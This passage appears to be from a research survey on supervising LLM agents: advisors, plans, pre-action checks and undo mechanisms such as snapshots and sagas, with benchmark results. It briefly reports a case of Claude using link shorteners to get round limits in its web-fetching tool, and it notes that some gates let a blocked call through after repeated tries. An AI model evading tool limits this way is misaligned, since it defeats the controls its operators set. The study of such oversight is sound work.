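Most of the advisors so far received no training in giving useful advice. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, built a method called Caddie that rewards an advisor only for what happens after the agent reads its comments. Training works as follows:

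1. An agent starts a task, and the program pauses it at a random step.
2. The advisor reads everything so far and writes 16 alternative comments.
3. For each comment, the agent continues from the same point to the end of the task.
4. Comments that led to success become more likely in future, and comments that led to failure become less likely.

The agent itself never changes. A comment's reward R is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the training signal compares this with the other comments on the same situation:

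A = (R − average R)/(standard deviation of R).

If 4 of the 16 comments lead to success, each of those 4 gets a signal of about +1.7 and each of the other 12 gets about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the program discards the group, because the results give no way to tell which comments are better. Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong, which avoids the trouble Li's team had found with locating errors.

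After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. With a trained advisor, the success rate of a small agent, Qwen3-4B, rose from 23.8% to 49.7% on 134 unseen ALFWorld games. With untrained advisors, it was 20.2% when the advisor was the same small model and 30.2% when it was the much larger Kimi K3. Learning how this kind of agent responds to comments evidently helped the advisor more than greater knowledge of the world.

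An agent can usually recover from mistakes in ALFWorld, so the customer service results are more relevant to actions with lasting effects. For these, Polezhaev and colleagues tested their advisors on τ³-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. The advisors had trained only on answering factual questions.

| Advisor | Qwen3-4B, retail | Qwen3-4B, airline | Qwen3.8-27B, retail | Qwen3.8-27B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
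| None | 44.7% | 31.3% | 50.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.5% | 31.9% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 40.3% | 27.5% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Agent-RRM | 40.6% | 33.8% | 44.1% | 49.4% |
| Caddie | 48.8% | 36.9% | 58.1% | 78.1% |

Caddie and a second version with slightly different training both helped in all four cases. Agent-RRM, an earlier model that another team trained to critique agents' runs, lowered the larger agent's score by 25 points on airline tasks. The tests included only 40 retail and 20 airline tasks, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the results are good evidence that advice can help when actions change a database.

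In one retail task, a customer wanted a new shipping address and a different watch on the same order, but changing the watch locks the address. After the untrained Qwen advisor recommended more checking, the agent changed the watch first and then could not change the address. After Caddie advised making both changes and listed the address before the watch, the agent updated the address first, and both changes went through.

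In another run, the rules allowed only one return or exchange per order. The customer had dropped two planned exchanges and decided to return a water bottle. After Agent-RRM's comment, which mostly graded earlier tool calls, the agent exchanged a lamp, which blocked the return. Caddie's comment named the return as the next action. Polezhaev and colleagues chose both runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often this happens. In both, the useful comment came after one step but before the irreversible one, and it named the actions to take, as a good plan would have done.

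A difference of one step can decide whether advice works. On airline tasks, advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong booking record, while similar advice at step 3 sometimes came after the agent had committed to it. On multi-step questions, a comment at step 3 left Qwen3-4B with 17.8% success, below the 21.6% it reached alone, while a comment at step 4 raised it to 30.9%. The later comment may have worked better because the advisor had more evidence to read. Letting the agent ask for help avoids choosing a fixed step, but Anna's agent showed no sign of uncertainty at step 2, so nothing would have prompted it to ask.

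Caddie's training has the same practical limit as VoS's. The agent has to continue from the same point 16 times, so the environment must be restorable, which is hardly possible with live payments or emails.

### Learning when to stay silent

If advice does harm mainly by disrupting the agent, an advisor should give it only when it has something useful to add. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ADVISD*, trained an advisor that reads the interaction before each of the agent's responses and either writes advice or outputs a code for no advice, in which case the agent receives nothing from the advisor. Each piece of advice is removed from the agent's context after one response, so old advice doesn't build up there.

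The advisor is a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the agents are Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like Caddie, the advisor learns from the final result of each run. But the result is not enough to identify which comment was at fault, so another model reads the record of each imperfect run and proposes corrections to up to five of the advisor's decisions.

Many of these corrections are sensible but useless. Suppose an agent searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. A correction that tells the advisor to recommend looking up the number could prevent failures, but one that adds detail to its search advice would change nothing. Learning from that second correction could still make the advisor worse elsewhere.

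AdviSD filters the corrections by estimating whether the original advice made any difference to the agent. It takes the response that the agent gave and calculates how likely each word-piece, or token, would have been with the advice and without it:

c = average over tokens of [log P(token with advice) − log P(token without advice)].

If c is close to zero, the advice seems to have had little influence, and AdviSD discards the correction. It always keeps corrections to decisions where the advisor should have given advice but didn't. Commercial agents don't normally reveal their probabilities, so c is calculated with those of the advisor's own model. This makes c only a rough guide to what influenced the agent.

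The table shows accuracy on BFCL-v3, a test of using tools over several turns of conversation.

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Trained on final results only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Also trained on every correction | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Also trained on selected corrections (AdviSD) | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Training the advisor on the same number of randomly chosen corrections gave 62.9% and 60.6%, so the gain came from which corrections it learned from, not from having fewer of them. The option to stay silent was not enough either, because the untrained advisor had it and still lowered the scores slightly.

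It is unclear how much of AdviSD's gain comes from the advisor staying silent and how much from better advice. The closest test examined missed advice rather than unnecessary advice. When Agrawal and colleagues left out the corrections for moments when the advisor should have spoken, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

Without further training, the same advisors also helped on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Gemini's success rate rose from 84.0% to 91.3% on airline tasks and from 58.2% to 62.0% on retail tasks. Claude gained 7 percentage points on retail tasks and less than 1 on airline tasks.

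Advice has less room to help when an agent is already good. Gemini alone solved 91.5% of the telecom tasks. Adding a second copy of Gemini as an untrained advisor lowered this to 83.6%, while AdviSD's advisor raised it to 92.4%. With a baseline of 91.5%, an advisor that caused one in ten otherwise successful runs to fail would do net harm even if it rescued every failing run.

### Notices that a tool has failed

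An agent sometimes goes wrong because a tool gives it bad information in the usual format, such as a negative price or an old error page in place of a search result. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, describe a program that checks for this. It first collects rules that always held for tool results in runs without faults, such as that a price is positive or that an order's status is one of a few known words. When a later result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and adds a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the notice.

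The researchers tested the notices on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools. Four models attempted 80 tasks each, and the notices raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. In 62 of the 320 pairs of runs, the model completed the task only with the notices, and in 7 it did so only without them. A fifth model, tested separately, completed 5 of 80 tasks without the notices and 20 with them.

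Most of the benefit came from the list of alternative tools. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed it and left only the warning, the agents did no better than without a notice. Restoring it added 11.4 points. A generic warning with the list did about as well as a detailed description of the fault, though the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The bare warnings on HotPotQA may also have done so badly because agents were told to reconsider without being offered anything better to do.

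We can calculate recovery and disruption rates for these tests from the published counts. The τ-bench rows are for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Test | Failed alone (p) | Recovered (r) | Disrupted (d) | Threshold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, faulty tools | 89% | 22% | 20% | 48% | +17 |
| τ-bench retail, impossible order status | 88% | 32% | 0% | 0% | +28 |
| τ-bench retail, totals that don't add up | 30% | 60% | 26% | 30% | 0 |
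| AppWorld, wrongly formatted results | 22% | 29% | 8% | 22% | 0 |
| ToolMaze, working tools | 35% | 13% | 7% | 35% | 0 |

The first row has the same 89% failure rate as the ALFWorld pilot but almost four times the gain. The notices fixed a larger share of failing runs and broke a much smaller share of successful ones. An agent's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs an advisor, unless we also know how the advice affects its runs.

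In the last three rows, the notices rescued as many runs as they disrupted. With the wrong totals, nine runs improved and nine got worse. The agents could complete most of these tasks despite the fault, so there were fewer runs to rescue and more that could be disrupted. Even with working tools, 14 of 114 runs received false alarms, which appeared to help five runs and harm five, although some of these changes may be due to chance.

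The tests also contained far more faults than an ordinary workday would. The program detected only about 46% of the faults based on real incidents, which the rules had not been designed to catch. It did well on impossible values but missed most errors in plausible text.

Suppose the agent looks up the orders on Anna's old record and a faulty tool returns a negative total. A notice that points to the shipping system's own list of orders would arrive after this look-up, while the agent can still check the list before deleting the record. After the deletion, the same notice would help only if one of the listed tools could restore the record.

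The experiments don't cover that second case. Panthi and Abdelfattah changed only the text the agent saw, not the underlying data, so an agent that looked again could still find the correct information. They state that their results do not establish safety for irreversible actions.

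## What do side-by-side comparisons of plans and advice show?

Plans and advice have each helped some agents and harmed others, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and tasks. Testing whether plans have a bigger advantage when mistakes are permanent would require an experiment that varies both the kind of supervision and the agent's ability to undo its actions. Six searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no such experiment, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

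Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. They switched undo on and off for agents in ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent checks the run from time to time. If the run is going badly, the system can restore an earlier state, give the agent notes on what went wrong, or both. The table shows how many tasks DeepSeek-V3 completed.

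| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without undo | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| With undo | 69.4% | 76.8% |

The notes added 2.6 points without undo and 7.4 with it. We would expect this pattern if advice works mainly by repairing mistakes. But if the test had 271 tasks, as the percentages imply, the two gains differ by only about 13 tasks, which could be due to chance. The experiment also had no version in which a supervisor supplied a plan, so it tests only half of the hypothesis.

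### When to consult a stronger model

Sowietzki and colleagues compared early and late advice on the same tasks. The executor was Gemini 3 Flash, and the advisor was the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The advisor could comment before an instruction, at a stall, or just before delivery. In most versions, the researchers changed only the rule for choosing among these moments, which they call contact points.

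They also trained a rule, called ARIA, to make this choice. ARIA sorts each contact point into one of 24 situations, according to how far the run has got, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the advisor has already commented. During training, it tries both consulting and staying silent in each situation and scores every run as

G = Y − κN.

Here Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, and κ is a penalty of 0.02 to 0.03 per consultation. ARIA then picks the choice with the higher average score, so it consults only where advice has raised the success rate by more than roughly 2 or 3 percentage points.

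The table gives the success rate and cost per pass through the test tasks, averaged over three passes. In Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent types commands into a computer terminal.

| When the advisor comments | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| First contact point only ("Plan") | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
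| Start, end and stalls | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Every contact point | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Random contact points | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| When the agent system asks | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| When ARIA decides | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

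The Plan condition did worse than every other form of advice on all three benchmarks. It used few resources, but it may not have helped. Its success rate typically varied by 4 to 7 points between passes, so its gains on the first two benchmarks and its loss on the third could all be due to chance.

The amount of advice cannot fully explain Plan's lower scores. Plan allowed only one consultation per task, while the other conditions allowed up to four. But when the agent system decided for itself when to ask, it asked only about once every two tasks and still beat Plan by 5 to 17 points. It made 64% to 77% of these requests in the last third of the run. This is some of the best evidence that late advice can help more than early advice, although the procedure for involving the advisor was slightly different in this condition.

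The limit of four consultations also affected the condition that consulted at every contact point. The published consultation rates imply that an average SWE-bench run had about six contact points, so this condition often used them up before the end. ARIA made more than half of its SWE-bench consultations just before delivery. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, consulting at every point solved 54.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, more than ARIA, for about $28. On τ²-bench, the higher limit lowered success.

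A last-minute review makes sense for code because the agent can still revise its work. On the telecom tasks, ARIA made only 7% of its consultations in the last third of the run. None of the three rules trained on SWE-bench consulted at the first contact point, while two of the three did so on each of the other benchmarks. This would fit the idea that early guidance matters more when work is harder to redo, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and nobody measured how many of the actions were reversible.

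### Why one early consultation is a weak test of planning

Despite its name, the Plan condition is not plan-first supervision. The advisor comments only once, and that comment does not have to cover the whole task or state what should be true after each step. The advisor sends nothing later if the situation changes.

The underlying agent system makes its own plans and revises them when progress stalls, even without an advisor. The experiment therefore measures what one early comment from a stronger model adds to an agent that already plans.

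The condition with advice at the start, at the end and at stalls is closer to plan-first supervision, because the advice at a stall arrives just before the system revises its plan. This condition scored 11 to 17 points higher than the Plan condition. But it also included a final review, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that review from the effect of better replanning.

### A new plan or advice on the next step

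*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compares advice on the next step with a complete new plan. Its system, LivePlan, supervises agents that fix software bugs. The agents begin with the same four-phase plan as in the earlier study by Hirzel and Jabbarvand, who also co-wrote this paper.

Each time the agent chooses an action, a program checks the run against fixed rules before carrying the action out. The rules cover ten kinds of drift. Five of these block the action:

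- changing the code before locating the bug
- finishing without having changed the code
- submitting a change without checking it
- repeating the same reasoning without progress
- repeating the same cycle of actions

The other five let the action through and add a comment. Four apply when the agent stays in one phase for too long, with a threshold of seven consecutive steps. The fifth applies when the agent repeats an earlier action, such as opening the same file again.

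When a rule applies, the program selects a stock message. If at least five steps have passed since the stronger model last gave advice, the program asks that model for a specific next step instead. After a blocked action, the agent reads the message and chooses again. After blocking five actions in a row, the program lets the next one through.

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with two reduced versions. One sent only the stock messages, and the other dropped the rules and asked the stronger model for advice every five steps. They also tested SAGE, another team's method. In SAGE, the agent completes a whole run, and a stronger model then reads the run, but not its result, and writes a new plan. The agent starts again with that plan.

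The table shows the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Pro. The last two columns add up the three agents' recoveries and disruptions compared with a run without help.

| Help | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | Recovered | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% | – | – |
| New plan (SAGE) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% | 63 | 60 |
| Rules with stock messages | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% | 68 | 44 |
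| Advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 92 | 11 |

Rewriting the whole plan did worse than no help for two agents and better for the third. LivePlan did best for all three. It recovered slightly fewer runs than advice every five steps but disrupted only a quarter as many. The rules therefore seem to have helped mainly by preventing unnecessary advice. In one run with advice every five steps, the agent had just found the faulty code when the advisor told it to keep searching. The advisor suggested a fix five steps later, but by then the agent had decided to submit.

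Some of these differences are due to chance. When only bugs where two runs without help had the same result are counted, LivePlan's gains fall from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 points to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. The smaller figures are not necessarily more accurate, because excluding the other bugs may also remove many that the agent could have fixed with a little help. But on the remaining bugs, LivePlan beat advice given every five steps by only half a point with Gemini.

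SAGE often failed because its plans were precise but wrong. One plan included an instruction to change a class in a file that didn't exist. Gemini spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never fixed the bug, though it had fixed it when working without the plan. A replanning signal after the first failed search might have saved this run, but SAGE doesn't send such signals.

The result is evidence that a general plan with timely corrections can beat a detailed plan that nobody revises. It does not show that advice beats plans, because the agents with LivePlan also started from a short, general plan, and some of the rules enforced it.

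### What changes when edits are permanent

LivePlan benefits from code being easy to change. In one run, DeepSeek wrote an incomplete fix and got stuck testing it. At step 22, the advisor told it to stop testing and return to the main code. DeepSeek corrected the fix and submitted it at step 33. If each edit had gone straight into a running payment system, the same advice could have prevented further damage but could not have undone the effects of the first edit.

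LivePlan recovered 244 runs across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and in all of them the first intervention came in the first third of the run. About three quarters had more than one intervention. Repeated correction like this depends on wrong edits being easy to fix.

The blocking rules rely less on actions being reversible because they apply before the program runs them. One applies to submission, which ends the run and is the only step the agent cannot undo. A similar rule could have stopped Anna's agent from deleting a record before copying its orders. However, five of LivePlan's rules produce comments only after the action, and even a blocked action can go through if the agent repeats it enough times. Allowing this keeps a coding agent from getting stuck but would be dangerous for deletions.

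SAGE's poor results do not depend on easy edits in the same way. Its agents could undo the damage from a bad plan, yet the plans disrupted almost as many runs as they recovered. If edits were permanent, a good plan would prevent more lasting damage, but a wrong one would also cause more. It is hard to say which effect would be larger without knowing how often the plans were wrong.

### Other differences between the conditions

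The supervisor's ability can be mistaken for the effect of its method. Sowietzki and colleagues' advisor could solve more than three times as many SWE-bench tasks as the executor, so almost any way of passing on its knowledge might have helped. Comparing the advised conditions with each other is fairer because all of them used the same advisor. In LivePlan, the stock messages, which needed no stronger model, produced between a quarter and two fifths of the full gain.

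A stronger model can also misjudge what will help a weaker one. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs of household tasks by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tried replacing one action in each. To choose the replacement, they had a model finish the run several times from each option. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B finished the runs instead of the small model, the chosen replacement gave the small model a chance of success 25 percentage points lower. A plan that suits the supervisor may therefore work poorly for the agent.

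Advisors usually have more information than planners because they have seen what the agent's actions revealed. Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, separated the effects of planning and information in a study of agents that write programs for graphics chips. The agents worked with or without an explicit plan, and with or without reports from tools that test and time the code. Planning raised success when the agents had the reports and lowered it when they didn't. Every model did worse when the researchers gave the planner reports about the wrong program.

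They also replaced the plan with a meaningless template of the same length, to check whether extra text alone could explain the benefit. This mainly hurt the weaker models. The stronger ones did about as well with the template as with the plan, so the plan's content seems to have mattered less for them.

An advisor can also review a plan before the agent acts. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro criticised a model's plan, and the model revised it before starting work. On τ²-bench, the revised plans raised average reward by 0.03 to 0.07 across three models. If late advice beats a first draft of a plan, that may be because nobody reviewed the draft.

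The systems also differ in how strictly the agent has to follow the guidance. LivePlan can refuse an action, while ARIA's advisor can only comment. In 58% of ARIA's failed SWE-bench runs, the main problem was that the executor did not act on relevant advice. Agents also neglect their own plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports that DeepSeek-V4 kept to the structure of its plan in only about 25% of cases on SWE-bench.

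A plan and advice can also conflict. In *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026), specialist models advised an agent that already had a plan. In 12 rounds they recommended a different next step, and the agent kept its plan in ten and partly followed the advice in two. An agent that gets both may therefore gain less than the two separate gains added together.

Hidden resets and extra attempts can favour either plans or advice. In *After the Fix* (2026), the researchers restore the environment before agents try again with feedback, because the agents can't always undo mistaken entries in an audit log. The feedback also draws on a hidden check of the result that an ordinary supervisor would not have. SAGE also gives the agent a fresh start. The offline version of Li and colleagues' monitor both sees the whole run and rolls it back, so comparing it with the online version doesn't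 isolate the value of undo.

Supervisor effort may differ even when the agents have equal budgets. In Ashok and colleagues' games, every version of the agent gets the same number of steps, but calls to the supervisor don't count toward that limit. A version with many plan revisions and hints can therefore use much more computation than one without them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

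The basic experiment would use the same agent and supervisor in a single environment, such as a simulated customer database, with undo switched on in half of the runs. The agent could restore any record it had deleted or changed in those runs, but the restore command would fail in the others.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) provides matched environments of this kind for robots that learn by trial and error. In one task, a robot arm moves objects on a table, and an object that falls off is out of reach. In the matched version, a tray catches the object and the robot can pick it up again. As the researchers moved the target closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% without the tray and stayed at zero with it. Objects fell equally often in both versions, so the tray changed only whether the robot could recover from a fall.

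The technique should carry over to language-model agents. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) already scores agents with and without permission to rewind, on Sokoban and three other environments. It would remain to add the different kinds of supervision:

| Condition | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Neutral text | Neutral text |
| Plan | Plan for the whole task | Replanning signals |
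| Advice | Neutral text | Comments on completed steps |
| Both | Plan for the whole task | Signals and comments |

Testing each condition with undo on and off would make eight groups. The neutral text would match the real messages in length, as in Chong and colleagues' test. Every condition would have the same limits on supervisor calls and computation, and the same read-only database access for the supervisor. The agent could ignore any message. A separate test could enforce both the plans and the advice.

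Li and colleagues found that the steps where one kind of message worked best were barely related to the steps where another did. Sending later messages at a single fixed step could therefore favour plans or advice by accident. The experiment could instead choose the steps at random, or spend equal effort on finding a good timing rule for each kind of message.

In the first round, the researchers should give the agent and supervisor the same warning in both versions that changes may be permanent, so that the versions are identical until the agent tries to restore something. In a second round, they could reveal whether undo works, since an agent that knows it can't recover a record may take more care.

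The main result would be how much the plan's advantage changes when undo is off. If P is the success rate with a plan and A the rate with advice, this is

I = (P_off − A_off) − (P_on − A_on).

If the hypothesis is right, I should be above zero. In the earlier illustrative model, if switching undo off lowers the share of reversible errors from 75% to 25%, the plan's success rate stays at 52% while advice falls from 57% to 42%, so I is 15 percentage points. The experiment would need about 350 independent runs in each of the four groups in the formula to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Sowietzki and colleagues had 120 to 150 runs per condition, and many of those repeated the same tasks.

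The researchers should also count how often the agent damages a record and how often it repairs the damage. If the explanation behind the hypothesis is right, plans will reduce the number of damaged records about equally in both versions, and comments will lead to more repairs when undo is on. If plans outperform comments without reducing the damage, they must help in some other way, perhaps by keeping the agent on task.

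Some tasks should contain a fact that the supervisor can't learn from the task description or the database before the agent starts. For example, the simulated customer might mention halfway through that two similar records belong to different people. A plan to merge them would then be wrong, and the replanning signal would have to reach the agent before it deleted a record.

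## Can checks before each action, or undoing it afterwards, replace either?

A supervisor can also review an agent's action just before it happens, or make sure that someone can reverse it afterwards. At step 2, a reviewer could have refused the deletion of Anna's record, or someone could have restored the record from a recycle bin. But a reviewer has to recognise a bad action before the agent takes it, and undoing an action can only reverse effects that the company still controls.

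### Reviewing a call before it runs

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) adds a second model that reviews an agent's tool calls before the program runs them. This reviewer reads the conversation and the proposed call, then either approves the call or explains what is wrong with it. If it finds a problem, the agent writes a new call with the explanation in its context. This repeats until the reviewer approves a call or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

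Reviewing an action before the agent takes it avoids having to restore anything afterwards. If an agent deletes an alarm that it should have updated, it can recreate the alarm only if it still has the old settings. The agent only has to rewrite a line of text if the reviewer objects before the deletion.

Ta and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on one-step requests. They measured helpfulness, the share of the agent's errors that the review corrects, and harmfulness, the share of correct responses that it spoils. These are the earlier recovery and disruption rates, applied to single responses. The last column of the table gives the error rate above which a review should help, calculated from their figures with the earlier formula d/(r + d).

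| Reviewer | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Ratio | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first prompt | 30.2% | 14.2% | 2.1 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 34.9% | 12.9% | 2.7 | 27% |
| o3-mini, improved prompt | 36.8% | 11.7% | 3.1 | 24% |

Reviews can lower accuracy even at a ratio of 3 to 1, because the ratio doesn't account for how many errors there are to correct. The agent alone was wrong in only 9% to 15% of cases, so the rates for o3-mini imply that reviews would lower the agent's accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points. But accuracy rose by about 1 point on requests that a tool could serve and by 6 points on requests that none could, which is inconsistent with those rates. Reading the rates as shares of all cases doesn't resolve the inconsistency, because the agent would then have to be wrong in at least 36.8% of cases. The ratios may still be useful for ranking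 reviewers, but they are poor evidence that a review is worthwhile.

Ta and colleagues did not measure these rates on tasks that change a database, but they did measure success on τ²-bench, where up to five rounds of review per response raised the average from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole gain came from telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Success on airline and retail tasks fell slightly. The reviewed runs took 2.4 times as long.

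### Checking only the actions that matter

Reviewing every call uses a lot of resources, and most calls can do no damage. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that checks only write calls and hand-offs and lets searches through unchecked. A write call changes something, such as a booking. In a hand-off, the agent transfers the customer to a person or declares that nothing more can be done.

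Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's rules into yes/no questions, a logical formula that combines the answers, and code that computes facts from the records. When the agent proposes to cancel a flight, the code works out, for example, how many hours ago the customer booked. Kev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. An answer counts as "no" only if

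P(yes) ≤ 0.05.

If the code finds a violation or the formula fails, the program discards the call and gives the agent the reason. It does this at most twice for a write call and once for a hand-off. After that, the agent's next proposal goes through unchecked.

On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the gate helped all eight models. The share of tasks that a model solved in all three of its runs rose by 16.9 points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On airline tasks, which are mainly about making permitted changes to bookings, the average gain across six models was only 3 points, and two of the models did worse. Much of the telecom gain probably came from stopping agents from giving up too early, rather than from blocking harmful changes, because the hand-off check was active only on the telecom tasks. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

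A smaller experiment shows that the content of a check can matter. GPT-4.1 solved 50% of the airline tasks alone, 72% with the full gate and 68% with only the code checks. When the program sent back every write call once without checking it, GPT-4.1 still solved 50%. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, sending calls back unchecked helped as much as the full gate.

With a threshold of 0.05, JevAct objects only when the estimated chance of a violation is about 95% or higher, whatever the action is. On 260 airline write calls that the researchers had labelled as right or wrong, Kev's answers flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and only 2 of the 159 right ones. The gate therefore causes little disruption, which suits changes the agent can repair, but it misses too many errors to suit permanent deletions. In the earlier example, where a mistake lost the agent 100 steps, pausing to check was worthwhile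 at a 1% chance of error. A company could require much less certainty before blocking irreversible calls and accept more false alarms. It should also never let such a call through just because the agent has used up its revisions, which both JevAct and LivePlan's blocking rules do.

No threshold would catch every wrong call. Of the 101 wrong calls, 42 passed every question, because the questions cover the company's rules and not what the customer asked for. For example, the rules may allow a customer to move to either of two flights when the customer wanted the cheaper one.

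Even a check that misses two thirds of errors can be valuable over a long task. In the illustrative 20-step example, stopping 32% of errors raises success from 36% to 50%, almost as much as the plan did. Neither benefit shrinks when fewer errors are reversible. Using both a plan and a check raises success to 63%. These figures leave out false alarms and assume the agent replaces every blocked action with a correct one.

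### Steps that are acceptable one at a time

An agent enters a dead end only by taking an action that isn't viable, so a check that always recognised such actions would keep it out of dead ends. But checks like the ones in JevAct determine whether an action obeys the rules, and an action can obey every rule without being viable.

Suppose Anna's company has two sensible rules. The agent may delete a customer record if a copy exists, and it may delete temporary files when it finishes. The agent saves a copy of the old record as a temporary file, deletes the record, then deletes the temporary file. Each action passes its check, but together they erase the 37 orders.

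To stop the last of these actions, the checker has to detect that nobody has copied the orders to the new record yet. More generally, it has to determine what remains to be done and whether that is still possible. This is difficult in Sokoban, where checking whether a push is viable means finding out whether the puzzle still has a solution. A checker that could do this reliably could already do most of what a planner does. An explicit plan makes checking much easier, because the checker can compare the database with the plan's condition for each step, such as "the new record has all 37 orders".

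Agents can also get around a limit through a series of harmless-looking steps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude, the company's model, used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its web-fetching tool. A check that looks only at the address in each request can easily miss this, because a shortened link hides its destination.

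Blocking an action doesn't correct the false belief behind it either. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that keep notes from one task to the next. A note might wrongly record that a branch of the code is unprotected. If a check stops the agent from overwriting the branch, the note remains and can lead to the same attempt in the next task.

StateWise starts from the agent's proposed action and looks for the notes that led to it. It changes or removes one note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, that note mattered. StateWise then verifies the note by reading the actual settings, or by asking the developer if the question is about what the developer wants. It corrects the note, lets the agent replan, and checks the new action before execution. In 150 test cases, agents with corrupted notes acted correctly 93.3% of the time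 with StateWise and 38.7% without it. Every case included a false note, so everyday gains would be smaller. StateWise is a check that also works as a replanning signal, before any damage is done. The same approach could have been used to test the belief that Anna's newest record was the right one to keep.

### Three ways to take an action back

Databases, files and virtual computers allow the most complete kind of undo. The program saves a snapshot of the whole state before a risky step and restores it if the step was a mistake. Restoring the snapshot also erases everything else that has changed since. If customers place 40 orders an hour and the snapshot is three hours old, rescuing Anna's record this way loses about 120 orders. A log of individual changes avoids this because it lets the company restore a single record. The agent should not be able to delete the snapshots or the log.

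Rollback can also leave the company with a database that no longer matches what has happened outside it. Suppose the agent refunds Anna €80 and then makes a mistake, and the company restores the database to its state before the refund. The records now show that she is still owed the money, so the agent may pay her again. To prevent this, the company needs to record payments and messages in a separate list that rollback does not change.

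A staged commit delays the effects of actions instead of reversing them. The agent works on a copy, or inside a database transaction, and the changes go live together once a person or program has approved them. Programmers similarly propose changes on a separate branch, and emails can wait in an outbox. A reviewer who sees the whole set of changes is more likely to notice a bad combination than one who sees each action alone, and could spot that Anna's orders are missing from the final version. But some tasks need a real answer from outside halfway through. For example, an agent cannot enter a confirmation number in a traveller's calendar until the airline has issued one.

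For effects that have to happen during the task, there is compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem described the standard method, called a saga, in 1987. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If step k fails, the program runs

Cₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₂, …, C₁,

starting with the most recent. SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng published in 2025, applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. It keeps track of which steps depend on which, uses separate validators to check the agents' output, and compensates for completed steps when a later one fails. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel for a conference, and then finds the conference full, would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still have to pay fees, and a compensating step can itself fail. If each of five such steps works 95% of the time, all five work only 77% of the time.

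| Effect | Snapshot and rollback | Staged commit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted record | Full, if the snapshot is recent | Full, until the changes go live | Only if the data exists elsewhere |
| Flight booking | None, because the airline keeps its own record | Partial, if the airline offers a hold | Cancellation, often with a fee |
| Payment | None | Until the money leaves | Refund, if the recipient cooperates |
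| Message | None | Until it leaves the outbox | A correction |
| Disclosure of private data | None | Until someone outside receives it | Almost none |

Payments, messages and disclosures cannot be rolled back because another person or organisation now holds the money or the information. Restoring a company's own database does not change a bank's records or erase what a reader remembers. Staging, which holds an action back until it is released, works only up to that point and only if the developer knows which step releases it. An agent that pastes a customer's details into a web search has already disclosed them to the search company, and few developers would think to hold back search queries.

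### What undo does for advice

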